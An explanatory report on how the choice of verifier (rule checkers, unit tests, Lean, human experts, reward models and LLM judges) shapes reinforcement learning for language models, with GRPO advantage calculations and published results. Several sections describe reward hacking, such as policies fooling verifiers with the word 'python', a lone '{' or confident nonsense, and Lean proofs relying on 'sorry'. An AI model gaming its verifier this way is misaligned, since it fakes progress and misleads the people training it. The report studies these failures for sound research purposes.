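# How the Choice of Verifier Shapes Reinforcement Learning for Language Models

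## What is a verifier, and how does its verdict train a language model?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It draws each token from probabilities that depend on its weights, the billions of numbers inside it. In the first and longest part of training, the model predicts text that people have already written, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires a way to recognise good answers, but nobody has to write them out for the model to copy.

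A verifier scores a language model's answers. It can be a program that compares a final number with an answer key, a proof assistant such as Lean (a program that checks proofs in a formal language), a person, or a second language model. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that takes a question and an answer and returns a reward. The model in training is the policy, and one answer that it writes to a prompt is an attempt (papers usually say "rollout"). The reward is the only information about an attempt's quality that enters the weight update, so training cannot account for strengths or faults that the verifier does not detect.

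### One training step

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 77. The policy puts its final answer in a box so that a short program can find it, and the program returns 1 if the box holds 77 and 0 otherwise. When the prompt asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the verifier runs the function on a few inputs with known outputs and returns 1 if every output is right. Neither program reads the reasoning that led to the answer.

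The policy answers each prompt several times, with some randomness, so that the attempts differ. What happens to them depends on the algorithm. A common one is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One step of it goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Sample a group of attempts at each prompt from the current policy.
3. Run the verifier on every attempt.
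4. Turn each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the attempt lies above or below the average of its group.
5. Change the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

The updated policy then makes fresh attempts, and the cycle repeats. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 32 questions per step with 16 attempts at each, which required 512 verdicts per step. Over 10,400 steps, that makes more than five million verdicts, which partly explains why people like verifiers that take very little compute to run.

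The advantage in step 4 has a simple formula. If the group has $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, then attempt $i$ gets

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where $m$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they differ. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the prime-number question and two of them pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each pass gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The two large pushes up and the six small pushes down add up to zero.

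If six attempts had passed instead, a pass would get +0.58 and a failure −1.73. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the general rule for rewards of 0 and 1. With a success rate $p$, a pass gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. This rule gives large weight to a rare success on a hard prompt or a rare failure on an easy one.

In the basic version of the algorithm, the verifier scores only the finished attempt, so step 5 gives every token in that attempt the same advantage. If the model makes a mistake in the third line, corrects it in the ninth and boxes 77, the tokens containing the mistake also get +1.73. Training on many groups partly corrects for this, because useful steps appear more often in passing attempts than in failing ones. But if a bad habit doesn't affect the final answer, a verifier that checks only that answer won't correct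 it.

Most recipes add two restraints on how much the model changes, neither of which depends on whether an answer is good. The first is a limit on how far a token's probability can move before the policy samples fresh attempts. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, according to *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The second, which *DAPO* omits, is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

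GRPO differs from its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), by using the average reward of a group of attempts as the expected reward. PPO also compares each reward with an expected reward, but estimates it with a second network that is typically about as large as the policy and must also be trained.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation, and a variant called Dr. GRPO omits this step. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the division gives more weight to very easy and very hard prompts. In their simulation of 6,000 one-parameter toy policies, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 99%, while Dr. GRPO reached 88% in the same number of steps. The simulation can't establish whether a full language model would show the same gap. The choice affects how strongly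 each prompt influences the update. With rewards of 0 and 1, both methods push up the probability of every passing response in a mixed group and push down that of every failing one, and the verifier alone decides which responses pass.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight attempts pass, the mean is 1 and every attempt sits exactly on it. All eight advantages are zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight fail. Bay and Yearick prove an exact version for rewards of 0 and 1: when $k$ of $G$ attempts pass, the size of a prompt's update is proportional to

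$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

which for eight attempts is 0.5 at an even split, 0.43 with two passes, 0.33 with one, and 0 with none or eight. The rest of the update is its direction, the contrast between the average pass and the average failure.

Such silent groups are common. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, a group is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a prompt that the policy solves half the time, eight attempts almost never all get the same verdict. For one that it solves 5% of the time, all eight fail about two times in three. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B. At eight attempts per prompt, 44% of the problems would yield no update. At 64 attempts, 17% still would not, and 11% would yield none at any group size, because the model had solved them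 either always or never.

*DAPO* deals with this by discarding groups whose attempts all pass or all fail, and sampling new prompts until the batch is full. This raised the score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, from 42 to 50. The filter was the last of five changes added cumulatively, so the eight-point gain is its effect on a system that already had the other four. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter steers training towards prompts of medium difficulty, because hard prompts are the most likely to be discarded after every attempt fails. It proposes spending more attempts on hard prompts instead, but the number needed can be large. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts until a prompt has produced at least one pass and one failure as $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$, where $p$ is the success rate. That is 3 at a success rate of one half and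 about 100 at a success rate of 1%.

A model can learn from a verifier which attempts are better only if the verdicts differ. Eight attempts may range from nearly right to nonsense, but a verifier strict enough to fail them all, or lenient enough to pass them all, gives the model no information about the difference.

A finer scale of rewards can help. Rewarding attempts in proportion to the tests they pass, for example, separates attempts that would all score 0 if they had to pass every test. But dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of the rewards, so a reward of 10 for a pass gives the same advantages as a reward of 1. It also makes small differences within a group count as much as large ones. Suppose a language model grades eight attempts, giving seven of them 0.80 and one 0.81. The advantage of the 0.81 attempt is +2.65, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0,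 even if the extra 0.01 was an accident.

### When the verdict is wrong

A verifier's verdicts can be wrong, so this report distinguishes two rewards. The true reward is the score that a perfect verifier of the intended goal would give. The verifier reward is the score that the actual verifier gives, which training raises. In most real tasks, the perfect verifier is impractical to run or doesn't exist, so Egashira and colleagues experimented on sums of decimal numbers, where they could compute both rewards and watch them diverge.

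A false positive is a wrong or bad attempt that the verifier accepts. A false negative is a right or good attempt that it rejects. Which verdicts count as errors depends on the goal. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning is a true positive if the goal is correct answers, but a false positive if the goal is valid reasoning.

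In the earlier example, two of the eight attempts were right, and the advantage of each should have been +1.73. If the verifier rejects one of them because of its formatting, the other's advantage rises to +2.65, and the rejected attempt gets −0.38, the same as the wrong ones. If the verifier instead accepts both right attempts and one wrong one, all three get +1.29, so training encourages the wrong answer as much as each of the right ones.

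False positives do the most harm on prompts that are too hard for the policy, because there are few or no correct attempts to reinforce alongside them. If all eight attempts are wrong, a correct verifier rejects them all and the group provides no training signal. If the verifier accepts one by mistake, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, and training reinforces only that attempt.

The algorithm does not correct for any of this. Mroueh proved that, under idealised conditions, GRPO makes the policy more likely to succeed than the reference model. The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over answers, that the reference model succeeds at least sometimes, and that the first of the two brakes is off. Success here means only a reward of 1. The formula for the updated policy multiplies the reference probability of every accepted answer to a prompt by the same factor,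 and that of every rejected answer by a single smaller factor. The probabilities of two accepted answers therefore keep the ratio they had in the reference model, even if one answer is right and the other is an error the verifier missed. Gupta and Joshi also conclude from the proof that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

Reward hacking occurs when the verifier reward rises because the policy exploits the verifier's errors, but the true reward doesn't rise with it. The model doesn't have to intend this. If an attempt happens to trigger an error and scores above its group, similar attempts become more frequent. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted any output containing the word "python", and the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. Other errors only slow training. Which effect an error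 has depends more on its kind than on how common it is.

### The main kinds of verifier

The table follows Gupta and Joshi's survey in sorting verifiers by what they compare an attempt with, and it adds people and reward models.

| Verifier | What it compares the attempt with | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher | A reference answer, after extracting the final answer and tidying its notation | Pass or fail |
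| Unit tests | Known outputs for a chosen set of inputs | Pass or fail, or the share of tests passed |
| Proof assistant | A formal statement, under the rules of a formal logic | Pass or fail |
| Human | The person's own knowledge and instructions, often with other attempts alongside | A grade or a ranking |
| Reward model (a model trained on human preferences) | The preferences people expressed about earlier answers | A number |
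| Judge (a language model that reads and grades) | A reference answer, a list of criteria, or only the prompt | Pass or fail, or a grade |

Some researchers call rewards verifiable even when they come from below the third row. Mroueh, for example, counts a judge as a source of verifiable reward when a question has no reference answer. The formula for the advantage works either way, since it takes any number from any row.

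Training on verdicts first became standard practice with the verifiers in the bottom half of the table. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to rank the outputs of language models, trained a reward model to predict the rankings, and then used PPO to raise the language model's score from that reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) kept that set-up but replaced the reward model with a checking program. It used about 30,000 prompts from mathematics and from instructions whose constraints a program can test, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Lambert, who took part in the work, recalls that the name was going to be "RL with Ground Truth rewards", which didn't fit because a coding task can have many correct solutions. Researchers had been training models on the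 correctness of their answers since at least 2022, but *DeepSeek-R1* made the idea famous. Its first model went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 with rewards from answer matching, test cases and a format check. DeepSeek-AI kept reward models away from reasoning tasks, having seen policies hack them, but used them for general requests, which it had no program to check. Since then RLVR has spread to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where judges do the grading, often against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria for one prompt). *Lecture 5*, on the website of Lambert's book, describes current training as a mixture of all these rewards and says they are rarely cleanly separated in practice.

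## What changes when the same task is given a different verifier?

Here is a constructed example. A prompt asks for a proof that $n^2 + n$ is even for every positive whole number $n$, and the policy makes four attempts:

- A is a rigorous proof. $n^2 + n = n(n+1)$, one of two consecutive whole numbers is always even, and so their product is even.
- B is sound but has a gap. $n^2 + n = n(n+1)$, "which is therefore even". The reason is missing.
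- C is circular but polished. It runs to three tidy paragraphs, and the opening line, "let $n^2 + n = 2k$ for some whole number $k$", already assumes the conclusion.
- D is correct, terse and unusual. $n^2 + n = 2(1 + 2 + \dots + n)$, and that is all of it.

Suppose three verifiers grade these attempts. A proof assistant checks a version of each attempt written in the assistant's formal language. A mathematician gives B half marks. A fallible judge accepts any attempt laid out like a textbook proof and rejects D because it lacks that layout. The table gives each reward, with the resulting advantage in brackets.

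| Attempt | Proof assistant | Expert | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rigorous | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+0.90) | 1 (+0.58) |
| B: sound, with a gap | 0 (−1.00) | 0.5 (−0.30) | 1 (+0.58) |
| C: circular, polished | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.51) | 1 (+0.58) |
| D: correct, terse | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+0.90) | 0 (−1.73) |

The proof assistant and the expert both reinforce D. The judge suppresses it, and the push against D is the largest number in the table because D is the only one in its group that the judge fails. The judge also gives the circular argument the same reward as the rigorous one. If it makes the same mistakes on other prompts, the policy will shift towards long, well-formatted proofs, whether or not they are valid.

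The expert gave B half marks, but its advantage is negative because the group's average is 0.625. If B were in a group with three circular proofs, the same half marks would give it an advantage of +1.73. The proof assistant would reject all four attempts in that group, so the policy would learn nothing from them.

### Where the verifiers differ

Changing the verifier can change the language the policy must write in. An expert or a judge can read ordinary prose, but a proof assistant needs a formal proof, so either the policy writes one or another program translates the policy's prose. The translation can change the verdict. For example, Attempt B might pass if the translator filled in the missing reason.

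Verifiers also differ in how much of an attempt they check. A proof assistant checks every step, while an answer matcher checks only the final answer. A proof has no final answer to match, so an answer matcher is useless for this prompt. Experts and judges can check every step or only the result, depending on their instructions.

Verifiers also differ in how much compute or time they need. An answer matcher takes very little compute. A judge that writes out its reasoning uses about as much as the policy used to write the attempt (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *VerifyBench*). Checking a translated answer in Lean takes so much compute that *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does it once per group of eight attempts instead of once per distinct answer. People are far slower. At five minutes a proof, one mathematician would need about 43 hours to check the 512 attempts in a single training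 step of DeepSeek-R1.

Verifiers also differ in the kind of error they typically make. Answer matchers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, and judges err mostly by accepting wrong ones. But Gupta and Joshi warn against inferring the direction of error from the type of verifier. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, erred mainly in opposite directions in two tests. In a test they cite, where the wrong answers were made by corrupting right ones, the model accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the right ones. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) tested it on answers that are hard to check. With a low threshold for passing, the model accepted 46.4% of the wrong answers and rejected 8.3% of the right ones.

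### Rule-based checkers and language models on the same mathematics

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared verifiers on mathematics problems with reference answers, first on a fixed test set and then in training. The test set contained 8,000 answers to problems from four training datasets. GPT-4o labelled each answer right or wrong, and its labels closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

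Almost every answer that three widely used rule-based checkers accepted was right (precision above 99%), but they accepted only 86% of right answers on average (recall), and 78% on the hardest collection. Such rules can fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or "3 hours" with "180 minutes". Recall was lower on answers from stronger models, which solve more of the problems whose answers are complicated to write down. A checker that is adequate at the start of training may therefore get worse as the policy improves.

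Huang and colleagues then built a hybrid verifier. The rules grade each attempt, and a small language model rechecks only the attempts that the rules reject. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the same problems with different verifiers and averaged its scores over six mathematics benchmarks. The average was 41.0 before training.

| Verifier during training | Precision and recall of the second opinion | Average after training |
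|---|---|---|
| Rules only | – | 55.0 |
| Rules, then a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 0.68 and 0.49 | 57.3 |
| Rules, then the same model fine-tuned to verify | 0.73 and 0.62 | 55.6 |

Adding a second verifier to check answers that the rules had rejected improved results by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. The second verifier recovered only about half of the correct answers among those rejections. Fine-tuning improved it on both measures, but the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier was worse.

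The reason was reward hacking. After about 450 training steps, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier rose sharply, while the reward GPT-4o gave the same policy did not rise and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to pass the fine-tuned verifier by answering with a single character such as "{" or a long run of gibberish. The 55.6 in the table is the run's best score, from before training collapsed.

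Huang and colleagues then attacked a range of verifiers by replacing the answers to 471 problems with 13 kinds of nonsense, including empty symbols, gibberish and confident openings such as an assurance that the answer is correct. Fine-tuning had made their own verifier easier to fool, raising the success rate of confident openings from 21.7% to 35.0%. One general-purpose mathematics model accepted 77.9% of the fake answers that came with an explanation. Larger models were harder to fool, but not reliably so. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the nonsense on average, while its mathematics-specialised version accepted 12.0%.

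The exception was xVerify, a family of verifiers that output a verdict without writing any reasoning first. Such verifiers are called discriminative, as opposed to generative. xVerify's 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most 1.1% of the nonsense in any of the main categories of attack. Huang and colleagues suggest that a verifier which reasons in text gives an attacker reasoning to manipulate, and that training on a plain right-or-wrong label teaches a model to ignore surface features. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't distinguish between them. The robustness carried over to training. With xVerify as the second opinion, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdict throughout, and the score on AIME 2024 reached 21.7, compared with 15.3 at the best point of the rules-only run.

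The off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter verifier behind the 57.3 result accepted an empty symbol as a correct answer 23.6% of the time, but the policy never exploited this flaw. Huang and colleagues guess that their policy was too weak to find it. If so, the same verifier could fail with a stronger policy.

### What happens to the correct answers that a checker rejects

Rejecting correct answers also does harm, though it looks safer than accepting wrong ones. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 answers to mathematics problems that a common rule-based checker had rejected even though they were in the required format. Two language models independently re-marked the answers and agreed that 38.5% were correct. The researchers checked 200 of those by hand and found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not of all correct answers. The most common cause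 of these wrongful rejections was ordinary words in the answer or the answer key, followed by formatting and notation.

In training, these rejections leave some groups of attempts with no reward at all. Early in one run, the checker marked all eight attempts wrong for about half of the prompts, while the language models did so for only 35%. On the remaining prompts, roughly 15% of the total, the policy had solved the problem at least once but got no credit. Those are mostly hard problems, where a rare success would have had the most effect on training.

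Xu and colleagues' remedy is TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks answers that the rules reject and outputs only "True" or "False". Using it lengthened training by 6%. In training on 5,000 problems chosen because the rules tend to misjudge them, TinyV raised one model's average benchmark score from 51.82 to 54.46 and a mathematics-specialised model's from 57.17 to 59.97.

Nearly all of the first model's average gain came from the kind of problems that the old checker had been misjudging. Its score on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems picked because their answers are hard to check, rose from 58.64 to 68.68, while its scores on the three ordinary benchmarks changed by +1.00, +0.75 and −1.21. The specialised model improved more broadly, including a gain of almost five points on AMC competition problems.

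The choice of verifier also seems to affect a policy through the training data, because researchers who rely on rules often drop questions that rules can't mark. When Xu and colleagues trained the same two models on 5,000 problems with simple numerical answers, both scored lower on HardVerify-Math than after training on the harder-to-check problems, even when the rule checker alone did the marking. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also reports that a strong model-based verifier matters much more when the training data are hard to verify.

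### Combining a strict verdict with a graded one

Tao and colleagues started from the fact that rule-based rewards are all-or-nothing. They compared several verifiers on 750 answers to the HardVerify-Math problems.

| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule-based checker | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Math-Verify, library version | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| Math-Verify, as adapted in a training framework | 68.4% | 0.0% |
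| Generative verifier | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, low threshold | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, high threshold | 62.4% | 18.1% |

Two versions of nominally the same checker differ by 30 points in the share of right answers they accept. An audit that Gupta and Joshi cite similarly found that two configurations of one library disagreed on half of the mathematically equivalent rewrites of an answer. Knowing only that a verifier is rule-based is therefore not enough to predict what a policy will learn from it.

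Their method, HERO, uses the rules to sort attempts into accepted and rejected, and a reward model to rank the attempts within each pile. Rejected attempts get a reward in a band around 0 and accepted ones in a band around 1:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the rules reject} \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta u & \text{if the rules accept} \end{cases}$$

Here $u$ runs from 0 for the lowest-scoring attempt in the pile to 1 for the highest, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the width of the bands. With narrow bands, a polished wrong answer can't earn more reward than a right one that the rules have accepted. When the rules reject all eight attempts, the rewards still differ, so the group now provides a training signal.

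On test problems with hard-to-check answers, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 66.3 after training with this combination, 57.1 with the rules alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. A language model graded those tests, so the scores include its errors. The method also has a weakness if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. In a group where the rules reject every attempt, this division cancels out the width of the band, and the reward model alone determines which attempts are reinforced. These will include right answers that the rules missed and wrong answers that the reward model scores too highly.

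### How accurate a judge has to be

Yan and colleagues built a test for verifiers that are given the reference answer. It pairs each of 1,000 questions with one right and one wrong answer, and at least two people checked every label. The best judge, gpt-oss-120b, classified 95.85% of the answers correctly. A model with one billion parameters scored 44.15%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The rule-based Math-Verify scored 66.95%, largely because it did little better than chance on the half of the questions with multiple-choice or free-text answers.

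Judges are less accurate without the answer key. Qwen3-32B's accuracy dropped from 95.80% to 78.90%, and most other judges lost between 5 and 19 points. Without the key, a judge has to solve the problem, or at least find the mistake in someone else's solution, instead of just deciding whether two expressions mean the same thing.

Gupta and Joshi then used four of these judges to train a 3-billion-parameter model. Judges with accuracy of 81% or lower left the model worse than before training, while those with accuracy of 92% or higher improved it. None of the four fell between those values, so the experiment doesn't show at what accuracy training starts to help.

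*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark with the same name, covers more of science. Experts marked one model's answers to 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Models trained specifically as verifiers were the most accurate, with the best reaching 96.48% in chemistry and 89.07% overall, but they tended to reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. General-purpose models accepted more of these valid variants, such as "sodium chloride" for "NaCl", but also accepted more wrong answers. The verdicts also depended on the set-up, including whether the verifier was given the whole solution or only the final answer. Some models failed to reach a verdict when their output was limited to eight tokens.

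Above a certain level, a more accurate verifier seems to improve training only slightly. xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify at marking a fixed set of answers, but Gupta and Joshi report that using it as the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

### A Lean check in place of the answer key

Chen and colleagues asked whether a proof assistant could replace the answer key. Their policy writes ordinary solutions with a final answer, never formal proofs. It makes eight attempts at each problem, and the most common final answer becomes the candidate. A pipeline of language models translates the claim that this answer is correct into Lean and searches for a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, the attempts that gave this answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

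A missing proof is less informative, because the answer may be wrong, the translation may have failed, or the search may have stopped too early. When no proof is found, the method slightly penalises the majority answer and rewards each remaining attempt according to how many other non-majority attempts reached the same answer.

The table gives the average over nine benchmarks after training on the same 7,500 problems. The judge had no answer key either.

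| Reward during training | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Lean, rewarding the dissenters if no proof | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Lean, no reward if no proof | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Lean, rewarding the majority if no proof | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| Judge | 33.98 | 30.88 | 41.61 |
| Majority vote alone | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |

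Without reference answers, the full method came within 0.2 points of training with the answer key on one model, and matched or slightly beat it on the other two. The proof assistant doesn't account for all of that result. When unproved answers earned no reward, the Lean check did slightly worse than the judge on the two smaller models and better on the largest. Averaged over the three models, the two were nearly level, at 35.8 and 35.5. Much of the full method's advantage over the judge came from how it handles answers that Lean can't decide. Rewarding the majority answer after a failed proof was worse than not using Lean at all.

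The two verifiers' errors on the training problems fit this reading. Of the answers the Lean pipeline accepted, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% for the judge. However, the judge accepted 96.1% of the right answers, while the pipeline accepted 88.0%. The pipeline's false positives come from the translation, because a correct proof can establish a statement that differs slightly from the original question.

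### Why accuracy on a test set is a poor guide to training

Part of the problem is relying on a single accuracy figure, which depends on the mix of right and wrong answers in the test. The mix in training is different and keeps changing. On the harder version of Yan and colleagues' benchmark, which consists of answers that strong judges disagreed about, Math-Verify got 76.0% right and GPT-4o 72.6%. But 709 of the 1,000 answers in that set are wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would score 70.9%, even though no policy could learn anything from it.

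The answers change too. A test set contains answers written by other models, but in training the policy writes new ones and produces more of whatever passes. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier could improve on the test and still collapse in use because hardly any ordinary test set would include an answer that consists of "{". The answers also change as the policy improves, and a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to catch. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier working without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model and only 17% of those from a strong one.

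Even a verifier that never ranks two answers in the wrong order can be a bad teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this with reward models. They measure accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. This measure ignores how far apart the two scores are. What training needs is reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers that the policy is likely to write:

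$$V = \operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $x$ the prompt, $y$ an answer and $r$ the reward. If the likely answers all get nearly the same score, changing their probabilities hardly changes the average reward, and the policy has almost no slope to climb. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, with $V$ averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the score used for training.

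In silent groups, where every answer gets the same reward, the variance is zero. The variance depends on the policy's answers, so no verifier is best for every policy. For example, a verifier that distinguishes between a weak policy's answers may accept every answer from a strong one.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model as the true reward. They trained five imperfect reward models to imitate it and made a sixth by compressing the true scores without changing their order. The sixth was therefore perfectly accurate, but its reward variance was 0.111, while the imperfect models had variances between 0.314 and 0.630. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with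 accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

In the first couple of passes, training on one of the imitations even worked better than training on the true reward itself, but the lead was temporary. An imitation's accuracy matters more the longer training runs, because the policy finds the places where the imitation is wrong. The true reward then levels off sooner than it would if the policy were trained on it directly, and may start to fall.

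These experiments used an algorithm that, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the group's standard deviation. That division should reduce the effect of a compressed scale.

A verifier that works well on one task may not work well on another. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) used a larger model to score four answers to each question, then trained policies that read both images and text to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. On MathVista, a set of visual math problems, this raised accuracy by 9.6 points on the training questions and 8.0 points on unseen questions. On MMMU, which covers university subjects, average accuracy across six combinations of policy and verifier rose by 3.52 points on the training questions but fell by 1.42 points on unseen ones.

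Both runs would look successful if judged only on the training questions. The verifier explains only part of the difference between the two tasks. When Lin replaced its preferences on MMMU with correct ones, the gain on unseen questions was still only 0.80 points, so training on those questions could help little even with correct preferences. The verifier's mistakes account for the remaining 2.2 points, measured on a test of just 200 questions. Keeping only the pairs where the verifier was highly confident in the preferred answer turned the average loss into a gain of 0.98 points.

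## What does a proof assistant reward, and what does it miss?

Most research on training with a proof assistant uses Lean, though Isabelle and Coq (now Rocq) work on similar principles. In Lean, a mathematical claim and its proof are both pieces of code. The example in the previous section turned on the fact that $n(n+1)$ is always even. That fact and a proof of it take two lines:

```lean
theorem product_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by
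  exact Nat.even_mul_succ_self n
```

The first line is the formal statement. It names the theorem, declares that $n$ is a natural number (in Lean these start at 0), and gives the claim after the colon. The second line is the proof, which cites a theorem from Mathlib, Lean's library of formal mathematics. Proofs of hard theorems can run to thousands of lines.

When someone compiles this code, Lean expands the proof into elementary logical steps and passes them to the kernel, a small program that checks each step against the rules of the logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms, no matter who wrote the proof or how. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, for a missing proof. Code that contains it still compiles, with only a warning, so a training pipeline has to reject any attempt that relies on it.

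This guarantee is strong but narrow. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. The statement may not express the intended problem, and a policy may find a way to fool the software that runs Lean and reports the verdict. Both failures have caused trouble in training.

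### From a textbook problem to a reward

Mathematicians have stated far more problems in ordinary language than in Lean, so training usually begins by translating problems into Lean, which researchers call autoformalization. Google DeepMind fine-tuned a Gemini model to do this for its prover AlphaProof. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) puts the number of original problems at about one million. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the later AlphaProof paper, reports 80 million translated statements. That is too many for people to read, so the translations also need an automatic check.

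Compiling a formal statement is one way to check it, because Lean rejects undefined symbols and mismatched types. But a statement can compile and still be empty. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Autoformalization* (2025) warns that a translator rewarded only for compiling produces such statements, and proposes adding a measure of meaning to the reward. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the Meituan LongCat Team describes an open prover with 560 billion parameters. Its pipeline uses a language model to compare each formal statement with the original problem, so that model's judgments affect training before the prover starts writing a proof.

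The policy then attempts proofs, and Lean compiles them to determine the rewards. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems at every step. That makes 8,192 verdicts per step, 16 times as many as in DeepSeek-R1. A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise, and GRPO used these rewards to update the policy.

An otherwise sound proof with one missing step gets no more reward than a circular one. Accepted proofs also all get the same reward, whether they work through hundreds of cases or make clear why the theorem is true, so training doesn't favor proofs that people can learn from.

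ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) shows how well this can work. During training, the share of attempts that Lean accepted rose from about 50% to nearly 90% in a little over 1,000 steps. Accuracy also rose on 200 competition problems that the team used to track progress, as one would hope if the policy were learning to prove theorems. Attempts shrank from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000, and calls to Lean and other tools fell from about 15 per attempt to 10. The reward does not depend directly on length, but an attempt fails if it exceeds 64,000 tokens or 28 calls, so a policy that wastes fewer tokens and calls finishes more proofs.

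### Hard theorems give no signal

On hard theorems, most groups of attempts provide no training signal because every attempt fails. If the policy has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, all attempts fail in 72% of groups of 32. If the chance is 0.1%, they all fail in 97% of groups. Ren and colleagues describe the training signal for provers as sparse for this reason, and researchers have found several ways to make it denser.

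The simplest approach is to choose theorems of the right difficulty. *Seed-Prover 1.5* first ran its model on every theorem several times, letting it summarise a failed attempt and start again. It then dropped the theorems that the model proved more than three times and those it never proved under any kind of prompt. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) kept only theorems that the model proved in one to four of eight attempts, which left 3,800 for one model and 1,700 for another. The LongCat team instead saved the theorems that its model couldn't prove and tried them again in later rounds, when the model was stronger.

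*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof tackles a very hard problem by generating millions of related variants and training on them. Some of the variants are easier, and learning to prove them can help the system prove the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the competition. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days.

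AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them. This helps with machine-translated statements because many of them are false, and AlphaProof can still find disproofs of those.

#### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

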